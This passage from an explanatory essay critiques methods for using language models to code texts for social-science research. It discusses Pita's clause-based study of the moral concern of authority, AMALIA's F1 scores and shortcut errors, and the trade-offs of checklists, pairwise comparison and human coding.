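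The weights are harder to interpret than Pita suggests. If nearly every text in the sample refers to suffering, detection will get little weight even though the theory requires it. And because the regression learns from human labels, it will learn any shortcut the coders took. Pita hypothesizes that a conflict between the weights and a well-supported theory might expose such shortcuts.

### A test on the moral concern of authority

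Pita's June 2026 paper contains no original data. Pita promises a further paper that will formalise grain calibration and demonstrate it from start to finish, but it does not appear to be out yet. In July, however, *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) applied the method to authority, the moral concern with obedience, hierarchy and order.

The study used 748 Reddit comments, translated from English into Portuguese. Three models labelled each comment in two ways. They answered one question based on the whole codebook, and they also answered separate clauses, each with quoted evidence. A fixed rule combined four of the clauses:

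(D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃ → authority

D means that the comment refers to an authority or the social order. A₁ is a stance on obedience or order, A₂ is a judgement of someone's conduct or fitness as a holder of power, and A₃ is a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values. The "recovery gap" is the F1 of the whole-codebook prompt minus the F1 of the clauses. AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model with 9 billion parameters, was the main subject.

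| Model and language of instructions | F1, whole codebook | F1, clauses | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |

Pita concludes that the theory accounts for only about half of AMALIA's performance with Portuguese instructions, and that the rest probably comes from shortcuts. The gap doesn't establish this, because a model can also do badly on the clauses if the separate questions are hard for it. AMALIA answered yes to D for only 18% of the 448 comments in the main test, although human annotators labelled about half of the full set as expressing authority.

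The F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because half of the comments (374 of 748) had a positive label. A coder who answered "authority" every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA's whole-codebook prompt barely beat that F1 with Portuguese instructions and fell below it with English ones. GPT-OSS's small gap shows that separate clauses can match a single judgement, but this is not an independent test of the method, because Pita had tuned the prompts over seven rounds against human labels for the English data from which these comments came.

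AMALIA's individual errors are better evidence of shortcuts. In the main test, it applied the authority label to 46 comments for which the human coders had unanimously rejected that label. A panel of differently prompted copies of Claude Fable 5 attributed 36 of these errors to surface cues, including general moral outrage (14) and the mere presence of an authority figure (10). The copies agreed on only 63% of the comments before a further pass settled the rest, and no human panel checked their verdicts.

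The study also shows the limits of asking for quotations. In 54% of the comments that the panel examined as errors, it judged AMALIA's quoted evidence to be at most partly relevant, misquoted or missing from the text. Software can check that a quotation appears in the text, but not that it supports the answer. Quotations make errors easier to find but may not prevent them. Pita would have to run the same clauses with and without quotations to measure whether they also make the labels more accurate. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend extracting evidence before scoring, but they don't report its effect on accuracy.

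### When another method is better

The founder scale could itself become a checklist, because yes-or-no facts determine every level. Let E be 1 if the pitch mentions any evidence, T if it describes a real test, H if the founders set a threshold beforehand and C if the result changed a decision. Each is 0 otherwise, and any pitch with a test also counts as mentioning evidence. The revised scale is then

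score = 1 + E + T × (1 + H + C)

A pitch with a test and a threshold but no changed decision scores 1 + 1 + 1 × (1 + 1 + 0) = 4. A checklist like this is usually better when facts determine the score, because the researcher can see which answer was wrong. Anchors are more useful when the levels differ by degree, as with how closely a test matched real buying conditions.

Errors add up across a checklist. If a model answers each of four questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right for only 66% of pitches. The answer format can also affect the results. When Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business model was better than another, it almost always answered no, but it leaned towards yes on a five-point scale. A checklist made from a validated scale therefore needs its own validation.

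Pairwise comparison suits constructs whose levels are hard to describe, as long as the researcher only needs a ranking. Camuffo and colleagues give the example of ranking 50 pitches by novelty with 200 comparisons, an average of eight per pitch. Two models agreed on the ten most novel pitches, but the order of the middle 30 varied substantially. Reversing the order in which the pitches appeared changed 12% of the choices. A fund also can't use comparisons to determine whether even the best pitch is good enough.

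Human coding is often faster for small projects. Someone with 150 pitches could read them all in less time than it takes to write a rubric, recruit people for retranslation and produce 200 test pitches. Human coding is also better if the model fails the two-by-two test after several revisions, or if the answer depends on knowledge that neither the text nor the model contains.

Camuffo and colleagues advise against relying on models for high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, and for texts that require cultural understanding. They also advise against it for constructs whose validity is contested and on which experts meaningfully disagree. Idea quality may be one of these, given how little Hirota and colleagues' experts agreed about business ideas. If so, the researcher could have several experts score each pitch and report how their scores differ.
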